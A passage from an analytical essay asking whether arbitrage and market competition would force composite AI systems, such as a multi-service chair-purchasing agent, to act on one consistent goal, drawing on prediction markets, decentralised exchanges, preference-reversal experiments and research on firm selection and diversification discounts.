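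The two tickets may also differ slightly in meaning. Polymarket settled its election bets when the television networks called the result, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. For New York's daily high temperature, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who treats the two bets as the same can lose both. A similar difference could protect the chair company. If its price service counts a delivery as late after the promised date and its delivery service counts from the ninth day, their different odds may be consistent.

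Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always took the most profitable matching pair and held it until settlement. Over 800 days and 15 trades, the trader's money grew about thirteenfold after fees. A real trader with a large sum would have moved the prices, so the simulation is better evidence that traders left small price gaps unused than that they missed large profits.

### Cycles between cryptocurrency pools

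Cryptocurrency exchanges have real money pumps. A decentralised exchange such as Uniswap runs as a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that records transactions in batches called blocks. The program holds pools of two currencies each and sets each pool's price from the amounts in it. If the prices in different pools are inconsistent, a trader can change ether into one dollar-linked currency, that currency into another, and the second back into ether, and end up with more ether than they started with.

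In *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap*, Berg, Fritsch and colleagues (2022) searched the records of five currencies for such cycles in two periods.

| Period | Price of ether | Blocks with a profitable cycle | Mean profit | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September to 3 October 2020 | Fairly stable | 84 | 0.24% | 2.33 blocks |
| 23 December 2020 to 23 January 2021 | More than doubled | 1,061 | 0.35% | 1.43 blocks |

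The average cycle lasted about half a minute in the first period and less than 20 seconds in the second. A new block appeared roughly every 12 seconds, and one block is the shortest duration anyone could observe, so arbitrageurs were close to that limit by January 2021. The cycles were rare in calm conditions, appearing in 84 of about 140,000 blocks. More than half of the cycles in the second period fell on two days when the price of ether moved by over 20%.

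Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cyclic Arbitrage in Decentralized Exchanges*, counted 292,606 cyclic arbitrage trades on one version of Uniswap in eleven months, with revenue of more than $138 million. They also found that the best unexploited opportunity was persistently worth more than one ether, about $4,000 at the time.

Arbitrage is slower where traders have fewer tools for it. On Ethereum, the blockchain behind these exchanges, arbitrageurs can bid in auctions to have their transactions included. *Cross-Rollup MEV* (Gogol, Messias and colleagues, 2024) studied cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum that had no such auctions, comparing Uniswap's prices with those of Binance, a conventional exchange, over the first four months of 2024. On Ethereum the gaps closed within one block, or 12 seconds, but on the cheaper networks they often lasted 10 to 20 blocks. Most of these networks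 produce a block about every two seconds, so 10 to 20 blocks is perhaps 20 to 40 seconds.

Ordinary traders kept losing money while arbitrageurs closed the cycles. Berg, Fritsch and their co-authors also examined 108,667 trades of more than $30,000 and found that 27% would have gained at least $30 from a better route through the pools. The average improvement on those trades was 0.15%. A trader who overpays in one pool pushes its price away from the prices in other pools, and the arbitrageur who brings it back keeps part of the overpayment.

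### Why a trade closes a gap

Arbitrage corrects these prices because each trade changes them. Suppose one pool holds 100 tokens and $1,700 and another holds 100 tokens and $2,100, so the token costs $17 in the first and $21 in the second. Uniswap's rule keeps the number of tokens times the number of dollars in each pool constant (ignoring fees). A trader who buys five tokens from the first pool pays $89.47, because each one costs more than the last, and sells them to the second for $100. The token now costs $18.84 in the first pool and $19.05 in the second. A sixth token would cost $19.04 and sell for $18.87, so the trader stops with a profit of $10.53.

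The chair company's sales and furnishing services also value a chair at $17 and $21, but their valuations are fixed, so the prices stay the same however many chairs a trader buys from one and sells to the other. The gap lasts until the storeroom is empty, a budget runs out or somebody at the company notices. Arbitrage therefore corrects a composite system only if a component changes its price in response to trades, and a language model following a written instruction may not.

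Even when arbitrage removes inconsistent prices, the separate parts keep their own aims. The five trades move $10.53 from the pools' depositors to the arbitrageur, but each pool still follows its own formula for its own depositors. Traders who disagree about an election still disagree once its ticket prices add up to $1. Markets give the purchasing system only the weakest of the three kinds of unity, in which its choices look consistent from outside.

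### People who lose money on their own answers

Prices can become consistent even if no trader changes, so experiments on people are a better test of whether losses change how people choose. Most of these experiments use preference reversal. For example, a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 30% chance of winning $30 are both worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when they price each separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found this pattern in three experiments. They suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward.

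Someone who prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $8 and the long shot at $11, is open to a money pump. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $11, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $8, leaving her with no bet and $3 poorer. Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that this pattern seems to mean either that her preferences form a cycle or that her answer depends on how someone asks the question. Ford and colleagues found that language models' appraisals of flights and hotels similarly did not match their comparisons.

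Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out such trades on their subjects. The reversals became smaller in dollar terms but remained about as frequent. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used simpler bets, and most reversals disappeared after about three rounds of arbitrage. Reversals may also fade without an arbitrageur. In later experiments with repeated auctions, people reversed as usual in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices.

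The subjects seem to learn quickly, but these results don't show what they learned. The woman in the example can stop the loss by cutting her price for the long shot to $7, without reconsidering which risks she likes. An experimenter who only counts reversals can't tell this price cut from a change in her preferences.

Some evidence suggests that market experience can also make people's choices more consistent. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List studied the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with something just because they own it. At a sports-card show, he gave each of 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors,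 and the visitors who traded most often behaved much like the dealers. This comparison alone can't show that trading reduced the effect, because people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren tested the transfer more directly in *Rationality Spillovers* (2003). Their subjects made choices in two settings, and the experimenters arbitraged inconsistent answers in only one. Reversals became rarer in the other setting too. Because the same people answered similar questions in both settings, this is about the easiest kind of transfer.

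A component of a composite system may not manage even that. People in these experiments remembered their losses, but a model with fixed weights and no record of past trades treats every broker as new. A loss caused by the price service also doesn't change how the quality service behaves unless the builder updates it.

### Inconsistency that nobody collects on

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how inconsistent consumers' purchases are when no arbitrageur is exploiting them. Its money pump index is the share of a consumer's spending that a trader could have extracted by exploiting those inconsistencies.

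| Week | Price of bread | Price of milk | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $2 | 4 loaves, 2 cartons | $16 | $14 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | 2 loaves, 4 cartons | $16 | $14 |

Each week the household could have bought the other week's basket and kept $2, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. A trader who knew this could have bought the first basket at week 2's prices for $14 and sold it to the household at week 1's prices for $16, then done the reverse with the second. The profit would have been $4 on $32 of spending, which gives an index of 12.5%.

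Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Most of the households made inconsistent purchases at some point, and among those the index averaged about 6% of the spending involved. Some of this inconsistency may reflect changing tastes, such as a family wanting more milk in August than in June. But the households shopped repeatedly in real stores with clearly marked prices, and two years of experience did not make them consistent. No trader could buy groceries at one week's prices and sell them at another's, so none of the households lost money to a trader exploiting its inconsistency.

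### Which conditions composite systems meet

The quick corrections in these cases depended on visible prices, low fees, repetition and a counterparty who gained from the inconsistency. Composite AI systems usually meet one of these conditions well.

That condition is repetition. An orchestrator applies the same rule to every order, and a model such as GPT-OSS-120B almost always repeats its answers. But if the system has no memory, repetition helps only whoever is exploiting it.

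Anyone can read Polymarket's order lists, but the purchasing system's rankings are private. A broker can still discover them with a few test offers, which software will answer at any hour, but each broker has to do so separately. A crowd of competitors like the one that drove the profit on Polymarket's conversions down to cents is therefore less likely to form.

Trading costs depend on what the system trades. A 15-cent profit on a basketball bet is worth taking for a trading program because an extra trade costs almost nothing. A broker who moves a chair order between suppliers has to make calls, sign contracts and perhaps pay for freight. Composites that buy advertising space or computing time are therefore much more exposed to traders who profit from inconsistent choices than those that buy furniture.

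Of these conditions, composite AI systems most often lack the counterparty. Most companies let their purchasing or research systems deal only with their own staff and a short list of suppliers, few of whom can both buy from the system and sell to it. Even one that can may take the profit quietly, so that the company sees only slightly high invoices. The inconsistency then continues until someone reads them, as it did at the snack shop.

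Composites that trade on open exchanges are the main exception, since they meet all four conditions from the first day. Other traders would find a gap between two components' prices within seconds, and the builder would see the losses in the trading account. As with the surplus chairs, the cheapest response would be to let the components trade with each other first, which would leave each with its own objective.

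## Whether competition eliminates divided firms

Companies are composites too, and they have competed with one another for centuries. The chair company's finance department wants low bills, its facilities department wants chairs that last, and each has managers who argue its case. If competition forces divided organisations to act on a single goal, or replaces them with organisations that do, economists should be able to see this among firms. Several economists claimed to see it in the mid-twentieth century.

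### Surviving by beating actual rivals

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can predict what firms do without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic. In the same way, only firms that happen to make profits survive.

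Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that a business prospers if it happens to act as a maximiser would, and otherwise loses resources, so economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximised returns.

Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf." If every vendor of purchasing systems sells three services joined by a majority vote, the least wasteful system will win even though it is divided.

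Alchian also warned against inferring much from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. By the same reasoning, a conglomerate that has lasted a century is poor evidence that internal division is harmless, because it may have been lucky. One would also need to know how many similar firms failed.

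*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys later results on when Friedman's conclusion holds. One of them, from Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in 1999, concerns firms with uncertain profits. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out all its cash above some ceiling, so a run of losses will eventually use up its reserve. In this model, a firm that keeps more cash than its owners would like is more likely to survive than one that acts strictly on their objective.

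In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) show that competition need not reach a stable outcome and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Which firm is most profitable depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have already grown, so the ranking can change as firms grow.

### Traders with wrong beliefs

The theory gives more precise answers for financial traders, because modelers can specify each trader's beliefs exactly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this, and another thinks the coin is fair. They start with equal sums, and on every toss each spends everything on heads and tails tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Each head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads,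 the first trader has about 7.5 times as much as the second. After about 230 tosses with the same share of heads, the second has 1% of their combined money.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, a trader's survival depends only on the accuracy of their beliefs and on their patience, meaning how much they value future consumption against present consumption. Attitudes to risk make no difference, provided that the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds.

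This kind of selection removes false beliefs and impatience but does not affect other preferences. Two equally patient traders with accurate forecasts both survive even if one loves risk and the other avoids it. In the chair company, similar selection would give the three services the same forecasts, but they would still disagree about what matters.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If irrationally optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, rational traders may decide to spend more now and save less, and their share of the wealth can then shrink to nothing. Most composite AI systems operate in incomplete markets, since there is rarely a market for bets on specific events such as whether a particular order of chairs will be late.

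### How long the losers last

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004; final version 2006) models a stock market with two traders, one of whom is permanently wrong about how fast dividends grow. Each starts with half the stock. In one example, dividends grow by an average of 5% per period, with random fluctuations of 15%, but the mistaken trader expects them to shrink by 4%. If the fluctuations cancel out, this trader's share of the wealth falls from half to about 1% by period 25.

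That trader is very wrong. The formula in the paper also gives the times for smaller errors.

| Growth the trader expects | Error | Periods until the trader's share falls from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −4% | 9 points | about 25 |
| 0.5% | 4.5 points | about 100 |
| 4% | 1 point | about 2,000 |

Halving the error makes the process take four times as long. If the 5% growth and 15% fluctuations are yearly figures, as they appear to be, a trader who is wrong by one percentage point keeps a noticeable share of the market for many centuries. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) likewise reports that, with realistic numbers, selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow." It adds that if investors differ even slightly in their preferences, one with seriously wrong beliefs can come to dominate.

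An error can even help a trader. In another example from Kogan and colleagues, both traders are much more cautious, dividends grow by 12%, and the mistaken trader expects about 25%. In the long run, the mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth. Caution keeps the rational trader from holding the portfolio that grows fastest, while the mistaken trader's optimism offsets the same caution. The traders in this model consume nothing until the end, and the economy can grow without limit. Blume and Easley assumed otherwise, which is partly why they reached a different answer.

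A trader can also lose most of their wealth and still affect prices. In a version with 400 periods, the trader who expects growth of 0.5% holds about 0.01% of the wealth by period 200 if the fluctuations cancel out. By the same formulas, the stock still trades at half the price it would have without this trader, who has put almost everything into claims that pay off only if dividends collapse. Other traders would value an extra dollar very highly in a collapse, so even a small purchase of these claims changes their price a great deal, and the stock's price depends on the price of these claims.

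A component of an AI system could have similar influence. For example, a risk service with a tiny budget might still change many of the company's orders if it used that budget only on rare disasters that the other services ignore. This is an analogy, because Kogan and colleagues modelled traders in a market, not departments or services under one owner.

### Good and bad plants in the same industry

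Very large differences in efficiency persist within real industries. Chad Syverson reviewed the measurements in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.9 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one.

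The losses in the chair example are tiny compared with such gaps. A company that buys 1,000 chairs a year at about $110 each spends about $110,000. By the earlier estimate, a broker might take about $167 a year from it, or 0.15% of that spending. If plants can survive with half the output of their best rivals, a purchasing system can survive with that loss for a very long time.

Individual plants do change position. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. A plant 40% more productive than average this year would be 24% to 32% above average next year, and its lead would halve in about one and a half to three years. The spread across the industry remains because new leads and lags appear as old ones fade.

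In a 2008 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson used separate data on prices and physical quantities for American makers of simple products such as concrete, sugar and ice. They found that differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in technical efficiency. For example, a plant that wastes materials can stay open because nearby builders like dealing with it. New plants also charged less than established ones, so earlier studies based on revenue had understated how efficient the newcomers were.

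More recent work does not suggest that the pressure is growing. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), the economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found that the world's most productive firms had pulled away from others in their industries since the early 2000s. Ryan Decker and colleagues found in 2020 that efficient American businesses expanded less, and inefficient ones shrank less, than they would have in earlier decades.

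These studies measure efficiency from all causes, including old machinery and poor locations, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from departments working against one another. They do suggest that a disadvantage has to be much larger than most of the losses from incoherence estimated in earlier sections for competition to remove it within a few years.

### The price of owning unrelated businesses

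Research on diversified companies, which operate in several lines of business, bears more directly on internal conflict. Suppose a company owns a furniture maker and a shipping line. Investors value similar independent furniture makers at $600 million and similar shipping lines at $400 million, so the two businesses should be worth $1 billion. If the company's own shares and debt are worth only $860 million, it has a diversification discount of 14%.

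Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated that, from 1986 to 1991, diversified American companies were worth on average 13% to 15% less than their businesses would have been worth as separate firms. The gap was smaller when a company's businesses were related. They traced part of it to overinvestment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones.

*The Cost of Diversity* (2000), by Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales, attributes the subsidies to power struggles between divisions. In its model, headquarters has limited power over division managers, who can choose investments that protect their own division at the firm's expense. Money moves toward the better opportunities when divisions have similar resources and prospects, but it can flow toward the worst ones when the divisions differ a great deal. Data on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993 fit this pattern, and companies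 with more diverse divisions were worth less.

This is among the best evidence from firms for steps 1 and 2 of the argument, because it connects a conflict between components to a measured loss. However, Belén Villalonga questioned in 2004 whether the loss exists. Berger and Ofek had relied on the "segments" that companies define in their financial reports, and a company may group different activities in one segment. Villalonga used census data on individual workplaces to define the businesses more consistently. Her sample of firms showed a discount with the segment data but a premium with the census data. It is therefore uncertain whether divided firms are worth less than focused ones.

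Even if the discount is real, it lasted through the six years that Berger and Ofek studied, so investors had not quickly forced diversified companies to close it. But these companies did face pressure. In a second study, published in 1996, Berger and Ofek found that companies with larger discounts were more likely to be taken over, and that buyers of large diversified companies broke up more of the company when the discount was larger. The divisions these buyers sold generally became part of a focused business.

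Breaking up a company is an alternative to both patching and unifying it. A breakup removes the conflict by removing the joint decision, so the furniture maker and the shipping line each pursue their own business and deal with each other, if at all, at market prices. A builder could do the same with a composite AI system. The chair company could stop trying to reconcile its quality and delivery services and let one handle executive chairs and the other emergency replacements. Step 4 omits this option, which turns a composite into several narrower systems without moving it closer to a single goal.

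### What a firm makes and what it buys

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson answered critics of Drexler's AI services, including Shah, who expected one integrated system to outperform separate services. He compared their forecast with Marx and Engels's prediction that a main monopolist would dominate each industry and that these giants would then merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people found that prediction plausible, but Hanson writes that most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would become huge.

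The reason is what economists call the choice to make or buy. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. The chair company might therefore keep its price and delivery services together, because freight costs affect both, and buy quality inspections from outside, because an inspection is easy to specify. The most efficient size for a unit therefore differs from task to task.

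Hanson says both sides agree that outsiders can see and control the connections between services more easily than the services' internal workings. They disagree about how large the efficient units will be. He calls it a "vast exaggeration" to infer from the lack of visible structure in current machine learning that much larger systems will have little structure. He compares this to novice programmers' recurring mistake of overestimating how easily they can build large unstructured software.

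He also named reasons firms grow large that are unrelated to efficient production. Patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them favour big companies. The same factors could push AI services under one owner even if separate services did the work better.

Hanson's argument has a weakness when applied to AI. Companies decide whether to make something or buy it by comparing the cost of managing people with the cost of negotiating contracts, and AI may lower both. AI that writes contracts cheaply makes outside suppliers easier to use, while AI that supervises cheaply makes a large organisation easier to run. The history of human firms can't show which cost will fall further.

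Buying a supplier doesn't unify goals either. If the chair company bought Birch, Birch would become a department whose managers could lobby headquarters for orders. Rajan and colleagues studied this kind of conflict between divisions with one owner. Hanson's evidence therefore counts more against one giant system than for or against a system whose parts agree.

A commenter on an AI safety forum agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable. By "coherent" the commenter meant, roughly, that the parts of an organisation work well together and that little could be gained by using them differently. This is looser than having one consistent ranking of outcomes, though both senses rule out easy arbitrage between the parts. Another participant suggested, without claiming evidence, that small gains in intelligence might often make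 up for large losses in coherence.

Nobody in that discussion measured Google's coherence, and a company with one product and a handful of founders has little to disagree about. People also remember Google because it succeeded, which is the kind of case Alchian warned about. But the example shows that a company can become much more divided and still beat nearly all its rivals when it gains more from size than it loses through poor coordination.

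### What changes when the organisation is software

Some of the obstacles to unifying a divided firm are weaker for AI systems, most importantly the limited power of headquarters. A chief executive who wants two divisions to cooperate has to persuade managers with careers and budgets to protect. The chair company's engineers can rewrite the instructions of all three services in an afternoon, and the services have no budget to protect. Firms may therefore have stayed divided because their owners couldn't unify them, rather than because the owners had no reason to. If so, the record of firms understates how quickly builders could unify a composite.

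Good software also spreads faster than good management. A weak factory can't simply copy a strong one, partly because much of what the strong one does well depends on its staff's habits. But a software vendor can send a better orchestrator to every customer overnight.

How quickly competition eliminates a divided product also depends on how often customers reconsider their choice. Suppose a consistent product and a divided rival begin with equal sales, and the consistent one gains 1% on the other in each round. The divided product falls to 1% of their combined sales after about 460 rounds. That takes 460 years if customers reconsider once a year, and about nine if they reconsider every week. Few companies reconsider their purchasing software every week, so the real time would probably lie in between. A builder who notices the loss can fix the product much sooner.

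Easy software editing can also slow unification, because a company that can write a patch in an afternoon has less reason to work out a common set of rates. A human firm with a damaging conflict may have to reorganise, whereas the owner of a composite can add a rule and go on as before.

Companies can also replace the parts of a composite one at a time. If another vendor offers a better price service, the chair company can install it and keep the other two services. Competition then acts on each service separately, so the price service that finds the cheapest chair wins the contract even if its choices conflict with those of the quality service, because its vendor never sees the joint order. Years of such replacements could produce three excellent services that disagree as much as the originals did. Firms rarely face competition for each department separately, since a customer who dislikes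 a car maker's engines can't buy the rest of the car without one.

Buyers may want separate suppliers. A company with two vendors can threaten to move its business from one to the other, and a company that wants an honest check usually hires someone outside the team it is checking, just as investors rely on outside auditors. If the chair company values an independent quality critic, a vendor that folds the critic into one purchasing agent has made its product worse for that customer, however coherent the agent's choices are.

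Neither Bansal and colleagues' simulated market nor Andon Labs' shops can show how these pressures balance, because neither had competing products that differed only in how much their components agreed.

Rapid copying may also reduce the variety that selection needs. Some of Alchian's travellers kept moving only because they happened to take the road with gasoline. If most companies buy their purchasing system from a few vendors, who build on the same models and copy one another's designs, a divided system may have no consistent rival to lose to. Vendors would copy whichever design first sold well, including its majority vote.
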